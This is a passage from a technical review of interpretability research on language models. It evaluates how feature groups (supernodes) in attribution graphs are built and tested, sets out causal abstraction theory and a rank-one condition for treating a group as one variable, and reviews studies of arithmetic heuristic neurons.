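| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups are far more coherent than random ones, and they do better than human groups on feature detection. This is probably partly because the test asks a language model to match descriptions, which the automatic method also used to make the groups. Human annotators may also group features by their connections, which the descriptions leave out. On text detection, which uses the original texts, the human and automatic groups score about the same. The ordering on feature detection also held with language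 models from other companies as judges.

The wrong options in both tests came from ungrouped features. This may explain the jump from 81.9% to 93.4% when the method could sort every feature. With only the top 200 available, many relevant features stayed ungrouped and could serve as difficult wrong options. Once the method had sorted everything, the features left ungrouped were mostly irrelevant. Because the wrong options never came from another group, the tests also provide no evidence about boundaries between groups, such as whether a feature belongs in "Texas" or "Dallas".

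The pipeline also did poorly on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition problems, where earlier work had found one pathway for the exact last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. The pipeline produced labels such as "digit tokens", "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". Only 12 of 1,885 groups had a label that named an arithmetic mechanism, yet on a sample of 20 graphs the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The researchers conclude that such scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

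The structure may be missing because the descriptions left it out. GPT-5 mini relies on ordinary example texts, which had already misled Ameisen and colleagues about arithmetic features. *ADAG* instead clustered neurons using 10,000 additions and found groups with labels such as "sums near 42". Both the network and the method were different, but the result suggests that prompts from the task itself can reveal distinctions that general example texts miss.

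### How much can a label show?

*ADAG* tests a label by having a language model read it and predict the group's profile on each prompt. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas graph, machine-written labels averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for labels by a human expert. The machine had an advantage because its score came from the best of 20 attempts. Since people had made the groups, the test shows that a machine can describe a given group well, but not whether it would find the same group.

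A label can also be too narrow. When the researchers repeated the capitals study on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, one cluster was labeled "Sacramento S-capitals". Setting it to zero on the Dallas prompt reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. A reader who trusted the label would not expect this cluster to affect "Austin". The paper's text more plausibly describes it as a broad cluster for capitals.

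Labels from probe prompting can also be too narrow because each set of probes mentions only one answer. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland and found 148 grouped features in both. Fifteen of these belong to "say Austin" in the first graph and "say Sacramento" in the second. The researchers regard the change as appropriate to each prompt, but a feature that promotes both cities is probably better described as "say a capital".

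The language-model pipeline's strongest result is on questions that require an intermediate step. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts in the style of the Dallas example, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of the resulting graphs. Two of the other three graphs contained a suitable feature that the pipeline failed to group, and the third had none.

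A language model given a question about Dallas can infer from the question alone that Texas is the missing step, so it might look for a Texas group even where the evidence is weak. To prevent this, the instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions. The researchers also found that suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely. These results make it unlikely that the groups were entirely invented but, like other tests on whole groups, provide little evidence about individual members. A useful control would be to give the pipeline the Dallas prompt with features from an unrelated graph and check whether it still reported "Texas".

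### Do the methods agree with people, or with one another?

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic version of the Dallas graph with a human-made one published on Neuronpedia. Their method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". The human version has 21 features (22 in their appendix) in five groups.

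They scored both versions on completeness and replacement. Completeness is the share of the input to the chosen nodes that comes from grouped features, weighted by influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that flows through grouped features. The automatic version scored 0.83 on completeness and 0.53 on replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version, but it used about 22 times as many features.

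These scores measure how much of the graph the grouped features cover, not how the features are divided, so moving a feature from "Texas" to "Dallas" would leave both scores unchanged. The researchers also tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups, but the automatic groups required amplifying about 97 features at a time and the human groups only about 4. Most of the extra features therefore seem to add coverage but little control over the answer.

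In the side-by-side graphs in the work by Patel and colleagues, the automatic and human groupings differ mainly in their level of detail. On a prompt about the season after spring, the automatic method found a "say summer" group where the human annotators had a broader group for seasons. On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", it separated countries, nationalities and languages more finely than the annotators did. Both versions contain "basketball" groups for the Michael Jordan prompts. The paper doesn't report how often the two versions put the same pair of features together.

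None of the three papers reports how well automatic methods agree with each other. Their results are hard to compare because they use different units: *ADAG* uses neurons in Llama and Qwen, Birardi and Paulo use cross-layer transcoder features in Gemma, and Patel and colleagues mainly use single-layer transcoder features in Gemma.

The closest thing to a comparison is an experiment by Patel and colleagues, who used the *ADAG* code to build graphs of Gemma's neurons and then grouped the neurons with their own pipeline. They left out the spectral clustering, so the experiment compares neurons with transcoder features rather than one grouping method with another. The pipeline placed 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On one prompt about the capital of Vermont, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. The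 researchers suggest that many neurons have no clear concept to describe. Spectral clustering would have assigned those neurons to clusters too.

The test suggested earlier for human analysts would also work here, with all three methods applied to the same graph. Two methods would conflict if one consistently grouped a feature with "Texas" and the other grouped it with "say a capital", because they would be placing the feature at different steps of the computation. They would not conflict if their groupings differed only in detail. For example, a "Dallas Texas" cluster is compatible with separate "Dallas" and "Texas" groups.

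## When does a merged group act as a single causal variable?

An arrow from a "Texas" supernode to a "say Austin" supernode implies that the group has one level of activity, and that this level determines the group's effect on later nodes. Such claims can fail, as in a medical example that Spirtes and Scheines imagine in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

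The example comes with invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A person can have a medium total in two ways, one carrying a risk of 10% and the other 80%. The average risk in the imagined population is about 48%, so a treatment that brings the total to medium might help or harm. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would give one figure for the drug it tested without showing that another drug with the same effect on the total would have given a different figure.

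In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whatever mix of components makes it up. The total is now a well-defined cause of heart disease, but still not of another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. Similarly, whether a supernode acts as one variable depends on which later nodes and outputs the analyst wants to explain.

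### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of when a simple explanation is true of a complicated network. It treats the network and the explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. The network's variables are its activations, while the explanation's variables might be "state" and "capital".

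A map τ translates each state of the network into a state of the explanation. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation. The explanation M* is exact for the network M if, for every intervention I that the analyst allows,

τ(Solve(M with I)) = Solve(M* with ω(I)),

where Solve gives the values that all the variables take. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then working through the explanation.

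Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 and called it "exact transformation". In 2019, Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the explanation has a separate set of network units. Supernodes have this form, since an analyst normally puts each node in at most one group. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons, which the older definitions could not handle.

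A constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Analysts who draw supernodes do all three. They drop the features they consider uninteresting and merge, say, six "Texas" features into one variable. Merging the variables assumes very little, because the new variable's value could be the full list of six activations. Merging values is a much stronger assumption, because in this example it treats all lists with the same total as equivalent.

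Researchers usually test an abstraction with interchange interventions, which replace a group's activations with those the network produces on another input. They make the corresponding swap in the explanation and compare its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. This graded score is useful because explanations of real networks are rarely exact.

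### When is one number enough?

Direct effects in an attribution graph are linear. Suppose a group has m members with activations a₁ to aₘ, and let w(j, i) be the weight from member i to target j. The group then contributes

t(j) = w(j, 1)·a₁ + … + w(j, m)·aₘ

to the input of target j. The proposed single variable is a weighted sum of the activations, s = c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ.

For s to settle t(j), any change in the activations that leaves s the same must also leave t(j) the same. If the members can vary independently, this holds only when the weights into target j are proportional to the weights in the sum, so that w(j, i) = d(j)·cᵢ for some number d(j). Conversely, if the weights have this form, then t(j) = d(j)·s. One sum therefore settles every direct effect only if the matrix of weights from members to targets has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. (If all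 the weights are zero, there is nothing to settle.)

Take a group with two members and two targets, X and Y. Member 1 has weights (2, 1), so it adds 2a₁ to X and a₁ to Y. Member 2 has weights (4, 2). The group's contributions are

X: 2a₁ + 4a₂ = 2(a₁ + 2a₂)
Y: a₁ + 2a₂.

The weighted sum a₁ + 2a₂ determines the group's contributions to both X and Y. If member 2's weights change to (4, −2), Y receives a₁ − 2a₂ instead. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) still have the same weighted sum, 2, and both contribute 4 to X. But Y receives 2 from the first and −2 from the second. An analyst who knew only the weighted sum couldn't tell whether the group would excite or inhibit Y.

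Every group passes the test when there is only one target, because a matrix with one row can't have rank above one. A researcher who measures a group's effect only on the answer's score therefore can't find a violation. The test needs at least two targets that the members might affect differently.

The condition also differs from Ameisen and colleagues' rule that members of a supernode should have effects of the same sign on later nodes. Members with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) follow this rule but don't meet the condition. The condition allows opposite signs, as with weights (2, 1) and (−4, −2), where the members affect both later nodes only through the weighted sum a₁ − 2a₂. *ADAG* comes closer to the condition because its output similarity is highest for neurons whose effects are in the same proportions, but it doesn't require a perfect match.

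Weights would be exactly proportional only by coincidence, unless something enforced it. Spirtes and Scheines make the same point about totals. In their example, heart disease depends on the total alone only for particular values of the risks, and a standard assumption in causal inference excludes such cases. Random weights would almost never have rank one, so nearly proportional weights in a real group would be evidence that training had produced the match, either in the network or in the dictionary.

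Real weights will at best be nearly proportional, and an average measure of closeness can hide a large error for one target. In the failing example, the best rank-one approximation captures 88% of the total squared weight. But for the activations (2, 0), it predicts a contribution to Y of about −1, when the true value is 2. Researchers should therefore check the error for each target as well as the overall fit.

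### Correlated members and links inside the group

The derivation assumed that members vary independently. Suppose instead that the two members in the failing example always have equal activations, a₁ = a₂ = x. Then X receives 6x and Y receives −x, so the single number x determines both. More generally, if W is the matrix of weights and the columns of B are the directions in which the members vary, the condition is that WB has rank one. A group can therefore meet this condition on ordinary prompts but fail it when an intervention changes its members separately.

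There is some disagreement about whether an abstraction is good enough if it works only on ordinary inputs. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an abstraction that predicts correctly when two binary variables agree and incorrectly when they differ. One could reply that the abstraction is valid if the variables always agree on the inputs that occur. The post rejects this reply, arguing that interpretability is meant to reveal how an algorithm works and not only which outputs it gives. This seems right for supernodes when the analyst wants to predict what happens under new prompts or interventions, since correlations among features may not hold there. Validity on the inputs that occur may be enough for a summary of a single prompt.

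Links between members raise a different problem, because the members' relative effects can depend on how a researcher intervenes. Suppose that in the passing example member 1 also feeds member 2, with a weight of 0.5. If u₁ and u₂ are the inputs from outside the group, then a₁ = u₁ and a₂ = u₂ + 0.5u₁, and the sum a₁ + 2a₂ equals 2(u₁ + u₂). Member 2 counts twice as much as member 1 if the researcher fixes both activations, but they count equally if the researcher nudges the inputs and lets the members interact.

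Linear links of this kind change the weights in the sum but not the rank. If L holds the links between members and u holds their outside inputs, the activations are (I − L)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix from outside inputs to targets is then W(I − L)⁻¹, which has the same rank as W because multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. This holds only while the same features stay active. If member 2 passes its threshold only with help from member 1, the effects are no longer linear and a single sum may not exist.

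Groups that span many layers are harder to treat as a single causal variable. The "Texas" supernode that Hanna and colleagues drew for Gemma-2-2B has nodes in layers 4 to 20. A node in layer 10 can receive input from the layer-4 member but not from the layer-20 member. If the layer-4 member affects that node and both members affect a later one, their weights can't be proportional across the two targets. Such a group can act as one variable for nodes after its last member, or on prompts where the late members only repeat the early ones. It can't act as one variable for all the nodes in between if its members vary freely.

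Merging can also produce cycles, as with the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" groups. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction often creates cycles between variables even when the original model has none.

### What can each test show?

Researchers can test a group in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. Comparison with matched controls supplements the other tests, but it has its own entry because it changes what they can show.

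| Test | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong | Studies that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the group | The output needs something in the group | Other sets might do the same damage | *ADAG* |
| Steer the group | Its activity pushes the output in the predicted direction | The strength may be unnatural | Ameisen and colleagues; Hanna and colleagues; Patel and colleagues |
| Compare with matched controls | The effect is specific to these features | The boundaries between related groups | Birardi and Paulo |
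| Swap in another prompt's values | The group carries the information that the explanation gives it | The group may contain several variables | Lindsey and colleagues, approximately |
| Vary members with the sum fixed | One number summarises the group | The sum may fail on other prompts or targets | None of these studies |

The failing example shows why the last test is necessary. With activations (1, 1), the group contributes 6 to X and −1 to Y. Ablating the group sets both contributions to zero, and doubling it gives 12 and −2. These results fit a single variable because both members change by the same factor. An interchange intervention from a prompt with activations (2, 0) gives X and Y the same contributions they have on that prompt. The group passes this test too, because the intervention copies both activations rather than only their sum.

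To test whether a group affects later nodes only through its weighted sum s, a researcher could estimate the weights c, shift activity from one member to another while keeping s constant, and measure several later nodes as well as the output. The researcher would compare the results with those of a similar-sized change that does alter s. Because arbitrary combinations of activations might put the network in states it never normally enters, the researcher could instead find two prompts on which the group has the same sum but different member activations, and swap the group's values between them. If only the sum matters, the output shouldn't change.

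Birardi and Paulo provide evidence that suppression, at the other end of the ranking, shows little. In their swaps between US states, the original capital disappeared from the model's output in 93% of runs with labelled groups and 83% of runs with random sets. For questions about books, products and paintings, random sets removed the original answer more often than labelled groups did. These runs also amplified other features, so they don't isolate the effect of ablation. But they do show that when an answer disappears, this is weak evidence that a researcher has found the features responsible for it.

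### Swapping Texas for other places

In *Biology*, Lindsey and colleagues tried several swaps on the Dallas prompt. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento", and using "Georgia" features changed it to "Atlanta". The method also worked with places that are not US states. "British Columbia" features gave "Victoria", "China" features gave "Beijing", and "Byzantine Empire" features gave "Constantinople".

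These results are hard to explain as general disruption, because the new answer depends on which group the researchers put in. They also suggest that the later features that produce a capital can use information about many kinds of place.

The swaps are only approximate interchange interventions, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Features for places outside the United States had to be activated more strongly, and the researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into a computation about states. If so, "the place in the question" is not quite a single variable that can take any place as its value, even though every swap eventually produced the expected capital.

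### Swaps between every pair of states

In their 2,450 swaps between US states, Birardi and Paulo used feature groups for a city, its state and the state's capital. They scaled the original state's features by −2 and the new state's features by 20, and let attention change in response. They counted a swap as a success if the new capital appeared anywhere in the generated text, not just as the next word.

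The 72.8% success rate includes the results of two searches. For each pair, the researchers tried all seven combinations of the three kinds of group and kept the best. Where that failed, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 20, then searched more finely where the output began to change most quickly.

| Groups changed | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
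| City and state | 15.8% |
| City and capital | 15.9% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |
| Best combination for each pair | 69.8% |
| Best combination and strength for each pair | 72.8% |

The success rates for fixed combinations are a better guide to whether each group is a complete variable. Changing the state group alone succeeded in about a quarter of pairs, and adding the city group to the state and capital groups made the result worse. These results conflict with treating the usual explanation of the Dallas prompt, in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital, as an exact abstraction. If it were exact, changing any one of the three would be enough to change the answer, and so would changing all three consistently.

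The effect was even larger for questions about who wrote the book a character appears in. Changing the book and author groups succeeded in 66.7% of 90 pairs, but adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city and character groups represent what the model reads, while the other groups represent what it should produce. The default strength of 20 is also too high for many pairs, so these figures may understate how well the groups work together. When the researchers lowered the strength to 5, 37 of 42 failed swaps that used the Tulsa graph succeeded.

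Choosing the best combination after seeing the result favours the method, but the best combination depended mostly on the new state and often worked for many original states. A stricter evaluation would choose the combination using some original states and test it on the rest.

The comparison with matched random sets, which succeeded in 0.7% of pairs, isn't quite even. Each pair had three random sets and its own strength search, but the labelled groups had seven combinations to choose from. The paper also reports a 4.6% rate for random sets before the search, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% afterwards. Neither problem could account for the gap between labelled groups and random sets, because the city group alone, with no search, did better than either figure.

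A second control tests whether the labelled features succeed only because they are influential. For each pair, the researchers selected features from the two graphs, starting with the most influential, until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. These sets succeeded in 4.2% of pairs. They contained fewer features than the labelled groups, and the researchers changed each set as a whole, without trying different combinations.

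Choosing which groups of features to combine can greatly affect the success rate. In the experiment that always used "Austin" as the new answer, the 200 most influential Dallas features succeeded for only 2% of the other 49 states when treated as one set. The rate was 82% in an earlier version, where the researchers sorted these features by their automatic labels and picked the best combination. They discarded that version as an unfair control, but it suggests that much of the success comes from separating the features into useful groups and leaving some groups out.

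The same experiment gives some direct evidence about group boundaries. Swaps succeeded for 38 of the 49 states with the human-made groups and for 40 with the automatic ones. When the researchers kept the human annotators' features but shuffled the group labels among them, no swap succeeded, even with the same search over combinations and strengths. This control is more informative about grouping than random sets from elsewhere in the network, because all the features come from the same graph and selection. One weakness is that the features changed under the shuffled labels had less than a third as much influence as those changed under the original labels.

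These tests of human and automatic groups cover only the Texas features that the researchers amplified. The features they suppressed for the other 49 states always came from the automatic method, because nobody had published hand-made graphs for those states.

Some failures show that a group represents something other than its label. When the researchers tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, its capital. When they tried to replace Windows with Oculus, the model's answer to a question about the company's founder included "Rift", an Oculus product. The groups carried information about Kansas and Oculus, but not in the form the explanation required.

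These experiments combine steering with matched controls. They aren't strictly interchange interventions, because those would give the features their natural activations, and the strengths that worked here clustered around 2.4 and 6.9 times the original values. Birardi and Paulo take three levels of interpretive claim from Geiger and colleagues and claim only the lower two. They don't think their method supports the third, which would require fully identifying the latent variables in the model's mechanism.

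### Could some mapping fit any explanation?

How much an interchange intervention can show depends on the map between the network and the explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The result holds provided the researcher tests the algorithm with values from real inputs.

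The proof also assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every output can be reached from some state of each layer, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, each hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign to that state whatever value the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the map can convert the result into a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. This works even if the algorithm's variables play no part in the network's normal computation.

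Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their task, a language model reads that two people found something and that one of them gave it to someone, and has to name the other person. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. The maps also worked well for trained models that were too small to learn the task. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network uses the proposed algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

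One reply is to require linear maps. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so part of their success may still come from fitting the map.

Another reply is to require that a map work on new kinds of input. The learned non-linear map failed this test when the training and test sets used different names. Sutter and colleagues accept that generalisation should be central to judging an abstraction, because their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or use it on unseen inputs.

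*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the debate to which interventions should count as evidence for an abstraction. It also reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences and, in a disputed case, in a model trained on the board game Othello. The lack of examples in large models supports using linear maps for now, though it may be partly because researchers have mostly looked for linear representations.

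The theorem is a weaker objection to supernodes than to learned non-linear maps. A supernode's features were trained without reference to the proposed explanation, and a weighted sum of them cannot store the right answer for every input. Analysts still have some freedom, however. A useful check, based on the random-weight experiments, would be to train a dictionary on a network with random weights, apply the same grouping and search procedure, and measure how often it succeeds.

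Requiring a linear map also allows a causal variable to have more than one dimension. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found linear features in language models that need more than one dimension. A group that represents a two-dimensional feature could have a weight matrix of rank two, so it would fail the test for a single sum even though it is one part of the network's computation.

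## What do arithmetic neurons look like when sorted into heuristic types?

Heuristic types group arithmetic neurons by the numerical pattern that activates them, regardless of what each neuron does on a given prompt. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule in a single neuron, such as "if the result lies between 150 and 180, make the numbers from 150 to 180 more likely". The model reaches its answer because many unrelated rules each make that answer slightly more likely, and no single neuron computes it.

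The study focuses on Llama3-8B and also covers three other open models, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts have the form "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. The Llama models treat every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step. Llama3-8B answers 95% of these prompts correctly, compared with 88% for Llama3-70B, 43% for Pythia-6.9B and 37% for GPT-J.

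### Finding the neurons

To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers used activation patching, which amounts to an interchange intervention on one component at a time. They took the replacement value from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. Let r be the original answer (158), r′ the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P\* the probabilities before and after the replacement. The effect is

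E = ½ · [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)].

If a replacement raises the probability of "38" from 1% to 3% and lowers that of "158" from 90% to 60%, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, and E is 1.25.

Only a few attention heads had large effects. They copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. A simple linear classifier could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards.

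The researchers then checked whether these components, which they call a circuit, are enough to do the task. They replaced the activations of everything else with averages over arithmetic prompts and compared the correct answer's logit with the highest logit of any token. Call this ratio NL. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The circuit scored 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but it is a ratio of logits and not an accuracy. An average below 1 means that some other token beat the correct answer on some prompts, and the score doesn't tell us on how many.

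Patching single neurons in the later MLPs showed that about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. For an average pair of operations, 54% of the neurons important to either one were important to both, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

### Matching neurons to patterns

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation as a heat map, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many maps showed clear stripes, bands or grids. From these they wrote down five types of heuristic by eye:

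| Type | The neuron responds when | Does 226 − 68 = 158 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Yes, for example a result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Yes, for example an even first operand |
| Pattern | The digits of an operand or the result fit a template | Yes, for example a result with 1 in the hundreds and 8 in the ones |
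| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | No |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | No |

They also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its neuron promotes the results that fit the pattern. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its neuron usually writes information for later layers to use, so the numbers it promotes directly can look random. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322.

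An automatic rule then tests each neuron against each specific heuristic:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the amount that the neuron's output promotes the correct answer to that prompt. (The researchers estimate this by applying the model's final output matrix to the neuron's output vector.)
3. Count the prompts that fit the heuristic, and call this number k.
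4. Take the k prompts on which the neuron scores highest. If at least 60% of them fit the heuristic, the neuron gets that label.

About 4,200 of the roughly 45,000 subtraction prompts have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron therefore gets the label "result from 150 to 180" if at least about 2,500 of its top 4,200 prompts have a result in that range. One such neuron, in layer 24, promotes "158" on "226 − 68 =", but also "157" and the other numbers in the interval. A neuron for results ending in 8 would narrow the choice to 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for results with 5 in the tens place would then favour 158 over the other two.

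The rule gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the rest.

### Ablating one type at a time

If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing the neurons for a heuristic should lower accuracy mostly on prompts that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't. The intact model had answered all of them correctly. On the fitting prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other prompts. This comparison is a good control for general damage because the model is tested on both sets with the same neurons ablated.

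The model still correctly answered most prompts that fit the heuristic. The researchers suggest this is because many neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their label, and because each prompt also fits several other heuristics whose neurons remain active.

A second experiment identified all the heuristics that a prompt fits, then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than it did after ablating the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that the prompt doesn't fit. This held in all four models, though the effect was weaker in Pythia and GPT-J.

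These results show that one can use the labels to predict which neurons a given sum depends on. They are weaker evidence that the types are the right way to divide up the neurons. For direct heuristics, the matching rule already selects neurons that promote the correct answer on the matching prompts, so we would expect removing those neurons to hurt performance on those prompts. Grouping neurons by an arbitrary set of results, such as 17, 92 and 240, would probably give much the same outcome, as long as enough neurons promoted those results. A better control would rank neurons by how much they promote the correct answer on each prompt, without using types, and then test whether adding the types improves the prediction.

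### Errors and training

The heuristics also ought to explain why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The incorrect prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' first guess that these prompts fit too few heuristics. They then added up how much the heuristic neurons promoted the right answer, using each neuron's actual activation, and found that the total was slightly higher for the correct prompts.

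The second result nearly restates the error, because a model answers wrongly when the right answer's logit is too low. The first is more interesting because it means we can't predict whether the model will get a sum right just from a list of the heuristics that the sum fits. We also need to know how strongly each neuron responds, which its label doesn't include.

To see when the heuristics arise, the researchers repeated the sorting on saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of labelled neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that kept their label until the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

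This is some evidence that the labels are stable, because a label that reflected noise would probably change from one checkpoint to the next. But the fully trained Pythia answers only 4% of subtractions correctly, and its best result, 75% on division, is largely because half of the answers are zero. Checkpoints of a model that was good at arithmetic would be a better test.

### How much depends on the list?

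The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types from patterns people can recognise and that a method without this bias would be better. A neuron can only get a label that is on the researchers' list. For example, one published subtraction neuron is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most, including 192, 384 and 96, are all divisible by 16. The list has no remainders for 16 because no neuron met the threshold for them.

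One neuron can also get several labels for what looks like a single property. The numbers that one addition neuron promotes most are all between 250 and 259, and its labels are "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "5 in the tens place". A multiplication neuron has three labels for divisibility by 13, one for each operand and one for the result. The types therefore overlap, and the number of neurons in each type depends as much on the list of types as on the network.

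The researchers chose a threshold of 0.6 to balance false matches against missed matches. They estimated both by hand because there was no independent record of what each neuron does.

A single threshold is also much stricter for some heuristics than for others. About 9% of subtraction prompts have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unaffected by whether the result is in that range would score about 0.09 on that heuristic, and 0.6 is strong evidence. But half of the prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron unaffected by parity would score about 0.5, and one that responded slightly more to even numbers would pass 0.6.

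For multiplication, the rule as written would label every neuron "even result", whatever the neuron did. About three quarters of products are even, because a product is odd only if both operands are odd. If 75 of 100 prompts have even results, any neuron's top 75 prompts must include at least 50 of them, an overlap of 0.67, which is high enough for the label. Nikankin and colleagues show a multiplication neuron that matched nothing, so their code presumably includes a condition missing from the description.

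The 91% is also hard to interpret because a neuron needs to match only one of many candidates. The modulo type alone has 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the result. A useful baseline would be how many neurons match something on the list when they play no part in arithmetic, or when their activations have been shuffled. The ablation controls don't provide this baseline because they compare one set of labelled neurons with another.

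Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, show how much the sorting can depend on the list of heuristic types. They looked for the neurons in Llama3-8B with the largest effects on addition and kept 320 in total. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%, so the finding that a few neurons are essential replicates very well. The sorting replicated less well. With the same threshold but a shorter list that covered only the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result, 66 of the 320 neurons got a label.

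They take this as a sign that a neuron's strongest activations give an incomplete picture of what it does. That may be true, but a list without ranges, operands or most remainders was bound to match fewer neurons. The share of neurons that fit a type depends on both the neurons and the list.

### Do neurons keep their type in words and code?

A label based on sums written in symbols might describe only how the neuron responds to that format. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) provides early evidence on this. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the output dimensions of an MLP in GPT-J by their effect on the answer. These dimensions are not the same as the MLP's hidden neurons. Half of the top 400 were the same whether the prompt used digits or number words. The overlap was only 22–23% with a number-retrieval task and 9–10%,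 the level expected by chance, with factual questions.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) study individual neurons and their heuristic types in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked neurons by activation patching, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition in Llama-3-8B, this left 784 neurons.

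The shared neurons matter in every format. When the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons in the later MLPs with averages, most of the signal for the correct answer remained. Replacing only the shared neurons' activations destroyed that signal. Keeping or replacing random sets of the same size had neither effect.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come from different activity in the same circuit rather than from separate circuits.

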